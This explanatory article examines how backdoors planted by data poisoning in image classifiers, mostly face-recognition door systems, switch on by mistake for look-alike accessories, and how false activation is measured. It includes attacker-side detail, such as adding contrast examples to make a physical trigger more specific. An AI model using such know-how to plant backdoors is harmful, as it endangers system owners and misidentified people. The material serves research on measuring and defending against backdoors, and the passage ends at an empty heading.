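# False activation of backdoors in image classifiers: how specific are physical triggers?

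## What a backdoor is and how it can switch on by mistake

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour that someone hides in the model during training and that a particular sign in a picture, the trigger, later switches on. The classifier works normally until a picture contains the trigger, and then it gives a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Some triggers are patterns that the attacker adds to the image file. Others are real objects in front of the camera, such as sunglasses, a sticker or a scarf, and many everyday things resemble them. A false activation happens when a picture switches on the backdoor without the attacker intending it to. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, called this a "critical and unexplored issue", three years after the first backdoor attacks on image classifiers appeared.

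### How a classifier learns a hidden rule

Suppose a company replaces its door badges with face recognition. The system is a classifier, a model that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list of employees. Rather than writing rules for recognising each person, the company collects photographs of the employees, labels each with the right name, and runs a training program on the collection. The model is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each photograph, the program compares the model's answer with the label, calculates a penalty that grows with the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. After many rounds, the model names the employees correctly even in photographs that were not in the collection, an ability called generalisation. A classifier would be useless without generalisation, but it also leads to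 false activation.

Now suppose that an insider slips extra photographs into the collection. They show various colleagues, all in the same red bandana, and every one carries the label "Ruth", the name of an employee whose access opens most rooms. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, had this sort of insider and this sort of door system in mind when they described the attack. Training then minimises a sum with two parts, which Wenger and colleagues write as

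$$\sum_{i} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) \; + \; \sum_{j} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)$$

Here ℓ is the penalty for one photograph and θ stands for the parameters. The first part covers the ordinary photographs x with their true names y, and the second covers the bandana photographs x′ with the label y_t, "Ruth". The training program cannot distinguish the two parts. The bandana photographs show different people, so the bandana explains the label better than any face does. The model learns to label anyone wearing the bandana as Ruth, because this rule lowers the second part without affecting the first. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) call this rule a shortcut in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*.

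Wenger and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including a bandana, and trained models to misidentify anyone with the object as a chosen volunteer, using each volunteer in turn. When a quarter of the training pictures were poisoned, one widely used type of network gave the chosen name to 98% of the test photographs that showed the bandana (the attack success rate) and correctly named 100% of the ordinary test photographs (the clean accuracy). A model without a backdoor had an attack success rate of 10%, about what one would expect when one person in ten really is the target.

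A backdoor is hard to notice because the model still has high clean accuracy. An owner who checks the model on ordinary photographs finds nothing wrong, and may even find a small improvement. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), models with a face accessory as the trigger reached a clean accuracy of 98.34% and an attack success rate of 99.19%, while an unpoisoned network had a clean accuracy of 97.86%.

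These two measures can miss false activations, though, because one uses pictures with the bandana and the other uses ordinary pictures. A door system could score 98% and 100% on them and still identify everyone in a woollen hat as Ruth.

### Triggers, targets and labels

A digital trigger is a pattern or other change that the attacker makes to the image file after the camera has taken the picture. The standard example is BadNets, in which the attacker stamps a small visible patch on a few training images and changes their labels (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*). To use such a trigger on a running system, the attacker needs access to the software between the camera and the classifier, which Wenger and colleagues consider a rather strong assumption. A physical trigger needs no such access, because the person only has to wear the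 red bandana in front of the camera.

Ruth is the target class, the wrong answer that the backdoor produces. The bandana rule works for any wearer, but an attacker can also try to limit a backdoor to a source class, the only class the model should misidentify. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, give the example of an employee whose special sunglasses make the system identify him as the chief executive, while anyone else wearing them should still be identified correctly. They argue that a physical trigger that works for everyone has little use, since innocent people would put the object on, be misidentified and report it.

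The insider's photographs carry false labels, which researchers call dirty-label poisoning. A person looking through the collection can see that the bearded man in the bandana is not Ruth. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem by altering only pictures that show the target and leaving their labels correct. It is also harder to do. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that the attacker can no longer use wrong labels to force the network to rely on the trigger. A photograph of Ruth in the bandana labelled "Ruth" teaches the model little about bandanas, because her face is already enough to predict the label.

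Dao and colleagues tried this simple version with sunglasses on five pairs of people. In four of the pairs, the model never mistook the source person in sunglasses for the target. A more elaborate method, which adds faint traces of the trigger to the target's photographs without showing the object, succeeded at least 85% of the time in all five pairs at its stronger setting. That is higher than usual for an attack with correct labels. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), such attacks generally need more poisoned pictures and succeed less often.

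### Four routes to a false activation

Chen and colleagues define a backdoor by the set of pictures that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, such as every photograph of a face wearing a certain pair of glasses. After training, the backdoor may switch on for a different set of pictures. A picture that switches on the backdoor but is outside the attacker's set is a false activation. This can happen in four ways.

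The most obvious cause of false activation is an object that looks like the trigger. For example, a door system might identify a visitor as Ruth because of her patterned headscarf. Chen and colleagues tested for this in 2017 by putting other glasses on the faces. They required that these "wrong keys" never activate the backdoor, and reported a success rate of 0% throughout. Later experiments with a wider range of accessories found much higher rates. Wenger and colleagues attribute this weakness to physical objects being more natural than digital patterns but "less unique". Dao and colleagues add that an attacker cannot foresee every similar object that people will wear.

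A backdoor can also switch on when an unintended person wears the real trigger object, such as a colleague who happens to own the same red bandana. If the attacker meant the backdoor to work for only one source class, this is a false activation. If the rule covers any wearer, the model is doing what the poisoned pictures trained it to do, but the attacker did not plan for this wearer and may lose the backdoor as a result. Studies differ on whether they count such cases, so their figures cannot be compared without checking this. Dao and colleagues measure these cases separately from look-alikes and consider them more serious, because misidentifying an innocent person is likely to raise suspicion.

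A backdoor might also switch on when there is no trigger-like object in the picture. The camera may be out of focus, a hand may cover the forehead, or an app may have given the photograph a reddish tint. Such a benign variation might alter the picture, as the model processes it, in much the same way as the bandana does. Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed and added noise to their test photographs, but they reported only clean accuracy and attack success. Their results show that the trigger still works when image quality is poor, but not how many blurred photographs of people without a trigger received the target's name.

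Finally, a natural feature of ordinary pictures can activate the backdoor. Suppose most of the colleagues in the insider's photographs had beards. The model might then connect beards with Ruth and give her name to bearded employees with nothing on their heads. Something like this seems to have happened when Wenger and colleagues used clip-on earrings as the trigger. Face recognition models rely on the middle of the face, but the earrings hung at its edge. The attack success rate reached only 69%, clean accuracy fell to 92%, and when the model misidentified people in ordinary photographs, it tended to name the target. The researchers believe the model had linked the false label to facial features that happened to occur in the poisoned pictures. The errors fit that explanation, although the researchers did not identify the features.

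Any classifier sometimes misidentifies people, even without a backdoor. To distinguish these ordinary errors from false activations, researchers can run the same pictures through a model trained the same way but without the poisoned images. Anyone who tested only the backdoored model would blame the backdoor for both kinds of error. Dao and colleagues, for example, chose a target who wore black eyeglasses in most photographs and trained a model with no poisoned images. It still identified 26% of the photographs of other people in sunglasses as the target.

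Missed activation is the opposite failure, in which the backdoor stays off even though the intended trigger is present. For example, the impostor puts on the bandana and the system returns his own name. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that attacks trained on a trigger with a fixed appearance and location become far less effective when either changes. A missed activation means that the attacker's attempt fails, whereas a false activation may expose the backdoor.

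### Why physical triggers are prone to it

A digital patch can have the same pixels in the same place every time, so a model can learn that exact pattern and little else, whereas a bandana never produces the same pixels twice. Even a flat printed sticker varies in appearance. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested stickers that already had printing errors at different angles and distances, under different lighting, slightly bent and partly hidden. Researchers who want a physical trigger to work therefore train on varied images. Wenger and colleagues took photographs indoors and outdoors against different backgrounds, then flipped, rotated and shifted them by computer to make more.

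The model has to learn what the pictures in such a collection have in common, and many rules would fit. The rule could be "this red bandana", but it could also be "any red cloth on the head", "any headwear" or "anything large across the forehead". All of these give the right answer on every training picture, because the collection has no pictures of people in headscarves or woollen hats labelled with their own names. Only contrast examples, which are correctly labelled pictures of things close to the trigger, would penalise the broader rules, and the basic attack doesn't include any.

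Wenger and colleagues trained models on photographs into which they had digitally pasted the bandana or the sunglasses. When people wore the real objects, the backdoor switched on about as reliably as it did with the pasted ones. This is convenient for an attacker, but a rule loose enough to cover both a pasted image and a real piece of cloth may well cover a different piece of cloth too.

Abad and colleagues compare a backdoored model to a cryptographic hash function. The model maps many different pictures to one region of its internal representation, and any picture in that region receives the target label. A hash function also maps many inputs to few outputs, but its designers make it hard to find two inputs with the same output, and no one does this for a backdoor. Their experiments used digital triggers, and they found the alternative patterns by deliberate search. The results are good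 evidence that patterns other than the intended trigger can activate a backdoor, but they reveal little about how often a passer-by would display one by accident, or whether physical triggers have more such alternatives than digital ones.

An attacker wants a physical trigger to work in varied conditions, but also wants the backdoor to stay inactive when the trigger is absent, and these goals conflict. Chen and colleagues distinguished a narrow backdoor, which responds to one particular photograph and slightly noisy copies of it, from a wide one, which responds to anyone wearing a given pair of glasses. The wide kind is the useful one at a door with face recognition, but it can switch on by mistake in far more situations. According to Wenger and colleagues, the trigger object must also be unusual enough that few other things resemble it, yet common enough not to attract attention.

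Recent attacks on other kinds of vision system face the same problem. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger for a system that locates objects in a scene, and trains on the mug from many viewpoints, at many sizes and in many places to make the trigger reliable. *FlowHijack* (2026), an attack on a model that controls a robot, aims for a trigger that is both reliable and specific. The trigger is an upside-down cup, and an upright cup is not supposed to change the robot's behaviour. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with the upside-down cup at anything from half to twice its normal size.

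Even a backdoor with a precisely stated condition can switch on by mistake. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, and the backdoor switched on in 0.47% to 3.92% of the video frames that did not satisfy it. In the video the researchers examined most closely, the false activations and the missed ones both came from frames very near the condition's limit.

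## How false activation is measured

Nobody can watch a backdoor switch on, so researchers infer it from the model's answers. They collect pictures that the attacker did not mean to activate the backdoor, run them through the model and count how many receive the target's name. For the door with face recognition, they might photograph the employees in headbands and count how many the system names as Ruth. The false activation rate is the probability

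$$\text{FAR}(U) = P\big(f(x) = y_t \;\big|\; x \in U,\; y \neq y_t\big)$$

f(x) is the model's prediction for image x, y is the true label and y_t is the target label. U is the specified type of unintended input, in this case photographs of people wearing headbands.

The condition y ≠ y_t excludes photographs of the target herself, because the system is correct when it identifies Ruth in a headband as Ruth. In a balanced set of ten employees, 10% of the photographs show Ruth, so classifying 10% of all photographs as her is not, alone, evidence of false activation. The same figure would be alarming in a model with 500 names, where only 0.2% of the photographs show each person.

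Researchers don't always exclude test items that belong to the target class, even when they measure the attack success rate. *BITE* (2022), which describes an attack on text classifiers, counts success only over items whose true label is not the target. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) includes every test sample that carries the trigger. Wenger and colleagues define their false positive rate as how often an accessory activates the backdoor, but don't state whether they count photographs of the target. If they do, and the model always recognises the target, a raw rate r in a balanced set of ten people corresponds to a false activation rate of (r − 0.1)/0.9. A raw 50% then becomes 44%, a small change, but a raw 20% becomes 11%.

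### Why the set of inputs needs a name

False activations are wrong answers, but they lower measured accuracy only if the test set contains the kind of picture that activates the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues' bandana models had 100% clean accuracy on about 107 photographs, none of which showed a trigger object. But when the researchers photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, more than half of these accessories activated bandana backdoors over 50% of the time.

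Adding a few headbands to the test set would barely help reveal false activation. If headbands appear in a share h of the test photographs and the model misnames a share r of their wearers, accuracy falls by h × r. In a hypothetical test set where 1% of photographs show a headband and the model misnames 60% of the wearers, accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points, which an owner would probably attribute to chance.

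High accuracy on a set of images limits how often false activation can occur in that set. If a model correctly classifies 98% of a set of blurred photographs, false activations can make up at most 2% of the set. This result doesn't limit how often headbands cause false activations.

An average over many objects has a similar weakness. The 26 accessories included masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and adding ten necklaces would probably lower the average rate without any change to the model. A separate rate for each kind of object is more informative, but it still depends on which objects are chosen. Dao and colleagues chose three look-alikes for each trigger, either varying its size, colour or shape or picking something worn in a similar place. Headbands therefore served as look-alikes for both the hat and the sunglasses. The researchers call their selection "entirely subjective" and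 warn that a higher rate for one trigger does not necessarily mean it is less specific than another. Their rates can show that false activation happens, but they are a poor basis for ranking triggers.

### Separating the backdoor from ordinary mistakes

To remove the ordinary mistakes that any classifier makes, a tester runs the same unintended inputs through a clean model, trained alike but without the poisoned pictures, and subtracts its rate:

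$$E(U) = \text{FAR}_{\text{backdoored}}(U) - \text{FAR}_{\text{clean}}(U)$$

E is the backdoored model's rate minus the clean model's, in percentage points. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) already uses this subtraction for attack success. It tests both models on the same samples with the trigger and measures the backdoor's effect as the difference between their success rates.

Subtracting the clean model's rate can change the result substantially. When Dao and colleagues tested sunglasses as a trigger for a target who usually wore eyeglasses, the clean model's rate was 26% for one type of network and 16% for another. Adding 12 pictures of the target in sunglasses to the training set raised the rates to 75% and 55%, increases of about 49 and 39 points. Attributing the full 75% to the backdoor would overstate its effect by about half. The sunglasses were the intended trigger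 here, but the same subtraction applies to look-alikes.

Wenger and colleagues also trained clean models but published accessory rates only for the backdoored ones. The clean models' average rate can still be bounded, because each of the ten volunteers was used in turn as the target. When a clean model misidentifies someone, it gives one wrong name, so the error counts as a false activation for only one of the nine other possible targets. With equally many photographs of each person, its false activation rate averaged over all ten targets is therefore its error rate divided by nine. Even a clean model that got every headband photograph wrong would average only 11%. Ordinary misidentification cannot explain average rates above 50%, although it could account for a good part of a rate near 10%.

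A fuller test also varies the trigger. The tester photographs people with and without the bandana, prepares each photograph with and without the variation being studied, and runs both models on all the versions. The table gives an example for blur, using invented numbers. It assumes 900 photographs of Ruth's nine colleagues bareheaded and 900 in the bandana, each in a sharp and a blurred copy.

| Photographs | Named "Ruth" by backdoored model | Named "Ruth" by clean model | Excess |
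|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No bandana, sharp | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| No bandana, blurred | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Bandana, sharp | 98% | 2% | 96 points |
| Bandana, blurred | 90% | 9% | 81 points |

The backdoored model names 126 of the 900 blurred, bareheaded photographs as Ruth. The clean model does so for 54 of them, because blur makes faces harder to tell apart. The excess is 72 photographs, or 8 points. But the backdoored model was already slightly worse on sharp photographs, so the part that comes from blur is

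$$(14 - 6) - (2 - 1) = 7 \text{ points}$$

The bandana rows measure missed activations, which blur raises from 2% to 10%. Blur can also activate the backdoor without a bandana, which these rows do not measure. The combined row matters less when the variation is a look-alike such as a headband, since few people wear a bandana and a headband together.

The subtraction compares totals, so it does not identify the 72 photographs. The clean model may have misclassified some photographs that the backdoored model got right. A tester who wants a list of likely false activations has to compare the two models' answers for each photograph.

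Two models trained on the same pictures can also behave differently by chance. Dao and colleagues repeated each of their main attacks ten times. Against one pair of people, a version of their strongest method succeeded 51% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. Attack success is a different measure from false activation, but variation that large in false activation would hide an excess of 7 points. A reliable comparison needs several backdoored models and several clean ones.

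Training a comparison model without the backdoor requires the original training pictures. The company that trained a face recognition door system can remove suspicious photographs and train again, but a customer who bought the finished model usually can't. The customer can still compare it with an unrelated face recognition model, though some of the difference in results will come from the other model's training.

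### What the published rates count

Researchers have measured false activation under several names, sometimes on quite different inputs. Two of the measures come from work on other kinds of systems or triggers. Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, planted backdoors in models that control a simulated household robot from images and written instructions. When a knife or a vase comes into view, the robot abandons its task and does what the attacker wants. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, used a digital trigger that differs for every picture. Their cross-trigger test adds the trigger made for one picture to another, where it should have no effect.

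| Measure | Used by | Inputs | What researchers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Wenger and colleagues | People wearing other accessories | Activations of the backdoor |
| False positive rate | Dao and colleagues | The source person wearing a look-alike | Answers naming the target |
| Suspicion rate | Dao and colleagues | Other people wearing the real trigger | Answers naming the target |
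| False trigger rate | *CIS-BA* | Video frames outside the trigger's spatial condition | Frames in which the attack occurs |
| False triggering rate | Zhan and colleagues | Scenes without the trigger object | Runs in which the model writes backdoor reasoning |
| Cross-trigger accuracy | Nguyen and Tran | Pictures carrying another picture's trigger | Correct answers |

The two rates from Dao and colleagues do not cover every case of false activation. Suppose the attacker is an employee called Ben, and the backdoor should respond only when Ben wears a certain pair of sunglasses. The false positive rate covers Ben in other sunglasses, and the suspicion rate covers his colleagues in the trigger pair. Neither rate covers a colleague wearing her own, similar sunglasses, although this is probably the most common case at a real door.

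"False positive rate" also has an older meaning in research on defences, where it refers to a detector's false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues use the term this way in their survey, and Dao and colleagues use it both ways in one paper. They give a false positive rate of 65.3% for a defence that screens incoming pictures, meaning it wrongly blocked 65.3% of pictures without the trigger. This doesn't measure how often the backdoor switched on. The abbreviation "SR" also has two meanings: the suspicion rate and the share of clean training pictures that a defence wrongly removes.

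In *CIS-BA*, where the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, the published range of 0.47% to 3.92% covers averages over three videos. For one combination of detector and attack, the rates in the three videos were 0.78%, 0% and 10.99%, so the average of 3.92% is not close to any of them. The missing clean-model rate is a bigger problem for the version of the attack that makes the person disappear from the detector's output. A clean detector also misses people sometimes, and without its rate for comparison, readers can't tell such misses from false activations.

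Zhan and colleagues have less need for a clean baseline because their model writes out its reasoning before it acts. They count a false activation when the model writes, for example, that it sees a knife and that this satisfies the "KNIFE law". A model without the backdoor would have no reason to write this. However, the scenes used for this measure contain no trigger object, so the rate does not cover activations by an object that the attacker would consider the wrong one. They also showed that the backdoor switches on in scenes with several vases of different appearance, and they counted these activations as successes. An attacker who wanted one particular vase to be the trigger would count some of them as false activations.

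The cross-trigger test uses something close to a look-alike, since the borrowed trigger is of the right type but belongs to another picture. Nguyen and Tran ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model correctly classified 94.65% of the ordinary test pictures and 88.16% of those with a borrowed trigger, a drop of about 6.5 points. These figures don't show which wrong answers the model gave, so they only establish that at most 11.84% of the pictures with a borrowed trigger were false activations. The share could be much lower if the borrowed trigger merely made the pictures harder to recognise.

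Zhan and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines false and missed activations in one number and rewards the model for starting the attack at the right moment. It has two ingredients. Precision is the share of activations that are intended, and recall is the share of triggers that activate the backdoor. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

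A single score that combines precision and recall can hide which kind of failure occurred. In one simulator, a model that falsely activated in 81.3% of the scenes without a trigger scored 0.655, while a model that never falsely activated there scored only slightly better, at 0.721. Missing triggers also lowers the score. If half of the test inputs contain the trigger, a backdoor that is always on has 100% recall and 50% precision, which gives a score of 0.67. A backdoor that never activates falsely but misses 44% of the triggers scores 0.72, although users would notice the always-on backdoor much sooner.

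None of these measures replaces a test of exclusivity, which requires altering the trigger by degrees until the backdoor stops responding.

### Small samples and rare attackers

Zhan and colleagues found no false activations in 100 scenes without a trigger in one of their simulators, after extra training on pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the trigger was present. The true rate could still be above zero. If the backdoor switches on by mistake with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false activation in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

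$$(1 - p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If the true false-activation rate is about 3%, a test of 100 trials will still show no false activations about one time in twenty. When n trials produce no false activations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% at that confidence level requires about 3,000 trials without a false activation.

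Those trials have to be independent, and photographs of the same few people are not. If the backdoor's response to a headband depends mostly on who is wearing it, 100 photographs of ten volunteers provide little more information than ten trials, and zero false activations in ten trials are consistent with a true rate of up to 26%. Video frames are even more alike. The *CIS-BA* video with the highest false trigger rate had 817 frames in which the trigger's condition was not met, but at 60 frames a second they amount to only about 14 seconds of footage.

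The effect of a given rate also depends on how many people walk past the camera. Imagine an office building with 2,000 visitors a day, of whom 100 wear something that resembles the bandana. If the look-alikes activate the backdoor half the time, the system names 50 visitors as Ruth by mistake every day. Now add one attacker, who wears the real bandana and succeeds 98% of the time. The attacker's expected share of all activations is

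$$\frac{1 \times 0.98}{1 \times 0.98 + 100 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.98}{50.98} \approx 2\%$$

This calculation assumes that the other 1,900 visitors never activate the backdoor. A test with no false activations in 100 trials could not establish that, because the true rate could still be 3%. That would add 57 false activations a day, more than all the look-alikes cause together.

A laboratory test of the same backdoor could suggest much higher precision. With 100 photographs of the bandana and 100 of look-alikes, there would be 98 intended activations and 50 false ones, a precision of 66%. At the building, precision is 2% because visitors in look-alikes outnumber the attacker by a hundred to one. For the attacker to account for half of the activations, the backdoor would have to activate for only about 1% of look-alikes, or one visitor a day misidentified as Ruth. If the attacker came once a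 month, the rate would have to be far lower still, because at the original 50% the system would misidentify about 1,500 other people between visits.

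## Real accessories in face recognition: similar objects and other wearers

In the office example, look-alikes activated the backdoor half the time. Experiments with real accessories have produced rates from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same objects. Much seems to depend on the ordinary training photographs, which the attacker may never have altered. In one experiment, 14 of 15 pairs of sunglasses never activated a backdoor when the training photographs included three people who wore eyeglasses. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained the models, all 15 pairs activated it every time.

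### Twenty-six accessories

That experiment comes from the study in which Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven trigger objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 showed no trigger object, and the researchers used four-fifths of these for training. A model with a quarter of its training pictures poisoned was therefore trained on about 428 photographs without a trigger and 143 with one.

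Every trigger except the earrings worked well. On VGG16, one of the three network types in the study, the other six had attack success rates between 98% and 100%. Wenger and colleagues then chose the bandana and the sunglasses to test for false activation, because both resemble many everyday accessories. They ran the photographs of the 26 accessories through models with each backdoor.

The researchers found that more than half of the items activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and they reported very high rates for hats and headbands. The headbands came in several colours, so the models cannot have relied on the bandana's colour alone. Hats and headbands have little in common with a bandana except where people wear them, which suggests that the models had learned something closer to detecting any object on the upper part of the head than to recognising the bandana itself. The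 researchers did not test this explanation directly.

The same looseness probably helps the attacker. Wenger and colleagues also used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana, in a setting that did not appear in the training photographs. They ran still images from the videos through a model backdoored with the bandana as its trigger, and the backdoor activated on 95% of the images.

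The sunglasses backdoor was more specific. Across the same 26 accessories, its false activation rate averaged 20%. Since this is an average and the bandana result is a count of accessories, the two are hard to compare, but the bandana's average must have been higher. "More than half" of 26 is at least 14. Even if the other 12 accessories had never activated the bandana backdoor, the average would have been above

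$$\frac{14 \times 50\%}{26} \approx 27\%$$

An average of 20% could result from quite different backdoors. Every accessory may have activated the sunglasses backdoor about one time in five, or five accessories may have activated it nearly every time and the rest never. An attacker would much prefer the second kind, because they could find out which five accessories activate the backdoor and how many people wear them.

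### How eyeglasses narrowed the sunglasses backdoor

Wenger and colleagues also tested 15 different pairs of sunglasses. Only one pair activated the backdoor at all, although sunglasses look far more like the trigger than scarves and masks do and so would be expected to cause more false activations.

These zeros also make it likely that the researchers left photographs of the target out of the count. Each volunteer was the target of one model. If the count had included her own photographs, and the model had recognised her in even a few of them, no pair of sunglasses could have had a rate of exactly 0%. If so, the 20% average needs no correction for these photographs, and it is higher than the 11% maximum that ordinary mistakes could produce.

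Wenger and colleagues traced the low rate to three volunteers who wore eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs, which served as unplanned contrast examples. If a model started to learn that anything over the eyes means "Ruth", it would mislabel these three people, and training would penalise the rule. Each volunteer had at least 40 ordinary photographs. If the three kept their glasses on throughout, training included around a hundred correctly labelled pictures that contradicted the broad rule.

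To check this, the researchers removed the three people from the training data and trained new models on the remaining seven. All 15 pairs of sunglasses now had a false activation rate of 100%, and the average for the other 26 accessories rose above 50%.

| Backdoor | Ordinary training photographs | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | 26 other accessories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Ten people, three in eyeglasses | 14 pairs at 0%, one above | 20% on average |
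| Sunglasses | Seven people, none in eyeglasses | All at 100% | Over 50% on average |
| Bandana | Ten people, three in eyeglasses | Not reported | Over half of them above 50% |
| Bandana | The same, plus photographs in five other bandanas | Not reported | Much lower, but not zero |

Removing the eyeglass wearers also reduced the number of classes from ten to seven, which makes an ordinary mistake more likely to land on the target by chance. This effect is too small to explain a rise from 0% to 100%. Even a clean model that misidentified every photograph would predict each of the six wrong people only 17% of the time on average, compared with 11% when there were nine.

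Fewer classes might also have an indirect effect. A classifier assigns every picture to one of its classes, so with three people gone, each remaining class, including the target's, may cover a wider range of pictures. The models also had about 30% fewer ordinary photographs to learn from. Removing three volunteers who did not wear eyeglasses would have separated these effects from that of the eyeglasses, because the classes would again have fallen to seven while the eyeglasses stayed in the collection. Wenger and colleagues don't report such a test. Still, a jump of this size for all 15 pairs, averaged over models with different targets, is hard to attribute to anything other than the eyeglasses.

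It is puzzling that the models did not respond to 14 other pairs of sunglasses. The contrast examples showed eyeglasses, which normally have clear lenses. Only the trigger pair had dark lenses, so a rule such as "dark lenses mean Ruth" would have fitted all the training photographs. Training with the eyeglasses apparently made the models rely on something narrower than the data required, perhaps the shape of the frame, but the published results don't show what it was.

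The eyeglasses did not make every backdoor specific. Wenger and colleagues trained the bandana models on the same ten volunteers, including those in eyeglasses, and these models still responded to hats and headbands, because the eyeglass images did not contradict a rule that any headwear is the trigger. But the eyeglasses did reduce false activation of the sunglasses backdoor, even by quite different kinds of accessories. The average across the 26 accessories was 20% when the training data included the eyeglass wearers and more than 50% when it did not. A contrast example thus seems to need some resemblance to the trigger, but it can also reduce false activation by objects that resemble neither the example nor the trigger.

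This may also explain why Chen and colleagues reported a 0% success rate in 2017 when they tested faces with the wrong glasses. If their ordinary training photographs included people in various glasses, the models would have learned to ignore most eyewear without any special effort by the attacker. Both studies could be right, because Wenger and colleagues obtained both results with one set of sunglasses. A figure for look-alikes is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report what the people in the ordinary photographs were wearing.

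### Training with other bandanas

An attacker who knows about this effect can add contrast examples. Wenger and colleagues tried this with the bandana and called it "false positive training". They photographed the volunteers in five other bandanas of randomly chosen styles and colours, labelled each photograph with the wearer's real name and retrained all ten bandana models. Then they repeated the test with the 26 accessories.

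The false activation rates fell considerably, even though the new training photographs showed bandanas and the test included hats, headbands and masks. Some accessories still activated the backdoor. A model trained to distinguish one bandana from five others can no longer rely on detecting something on the head, so objects that share only the bandana's position activate the backdoor less often.

It is less clear why some false activation remained. Five bandanas may be too few to cover the variety of things that people wear on their heads. The model may also have learned to treat those five as exceptions while keeping a broad rule for everything else. Testing the retrained models on unseen bandanas would help to distinguish these explanations, because if the model had learned exceptions, a sixth bandana would still activate the backdoor.

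Wenger and colleagues report the accessory rates of the retrained models but not their attack success rates, so it is unclear whether retraining made the real trigger less reliable. Some loss would be unsurprising. The trigger works in varied conditions because the model responds to bandanas in general, and the new photographs train it not to. In poor light or from the side, the real trigger might look more like one of the harmless bandanas. The results for the sunglasses models are somewhat reassuring for the attacker. With the eyeglass wearers in the training data, almost no other sunglasses activated the backdoor, and the trigger pair still had a success rate of 100% on VGG16.

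The cure also has a practical limit, because the attacker has to guess in advance which accessories people will wear past the camera. The system's owner may accidentally supply some contrast examples in employees' photographs. Glasses are common in these photographs, but many organisations ask people to take off their hats. A trigger worn over the eyes may therefore become specific without any effort by the attacker, while a trigger worn on the head remains prone to false activation.

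### Earrings and errors on bare faces

The earring models made errors on bare faces, where there was no look-alike to cause them. Wenger and colleagues attributed these errors to the earrings' position at the edge of the face. They checked this with class activation mapping, which highlights the regions of a picture that contributed most to the model's output. In a model with an earring backdoor, these regions lay on the face itself, whether or not the person was wearing the earrings.

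They then used image editing to move the earrings to the middle of the face and trained new models, which raised the attack success rate on VGG16 from 69% to 99%. Moving the bandana and the sunglasses down to the neck lowered their success rates to 72% and 81%. Whether the trigger was on the face evidently mattered more than which object it was.

For false activation, the more interesting numbers are those for clean accuracy, because they come from photographs without any trigger.

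| Trigger | Network | Clean accuracy, trigger on face | Clean accuracy, trigger off face |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 100% | 91% |
| Earrings | ResNet50 | 85% | 88% |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 93% | 63% |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 100% | 93% |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 100% | 66% |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 94% | 64% |
| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 100% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% | 78% |
| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 98% | 82% |

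In eight of the nine cases, moving the trigger off the face made the model worse at recognising people without it. The exception is the earrings on ResNet50, where accuracy was only 85% even with the earrings in the middle of the face. Wenger and colleagues' explanation for the earrings, that the model relies on facial features in the poisoned photographs instead, would therefore cover the other triggers too. People have these features whether or not they are wearing the accessory.

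The target's name was the most common wrong answer, so the models are unlikely to have merely become worse at recognising everybody. Confirming the explanation would require finding a feature that the wrongly named people shared with the people in the poisoned pictures, such as similar eyebrows or skin tone, and then changing that feature to see whether the errors disappeared.

Errors of this kind also inflate the attack success rate. The DenseNet models with off-face earrings had a success rate of 86% and a clean accuracy of 63%. The target's own photographs make up 10% of a balanced test set. If the 37% of photographs that were misclassified were all labelled as the target, the models would have labelled up to 47% of ordinary photographs as her, and the earrings would have raised the rate by only 39 points. Their true contribution is between 39 and 86 points, depending on how many of the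 errors were the target's label and how accurately the models classified her own photographs. The usual method of subtracting a clean model's 10% would give 76 points.

Smaller triggers in their usual positions also lowered clean accuracy somewhat. On DenseNet, models with dot stickers correctly named 90% of the people in ordinary photographs and models with tattoos 92% or 93%, while models without a backdoor named everyone correctly. The sunglasses models reached 99%. Some of the errors with stickers and tattoos could be false activations, but the researchers discuss wrong names only for triggers off the face.

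An attacker therefore has little reason to choose a trigger like the earrings. The false activations lower accuracy on the photographs that an owner uses for testing, and a model with 63% accuracy would be useless anyway. The bandana is more dangerous for the owner. The VGG16 models with this trigger made no mistakes on bareheaded people, and false activations appear only when someone wears a hat.

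### A trigger for one person

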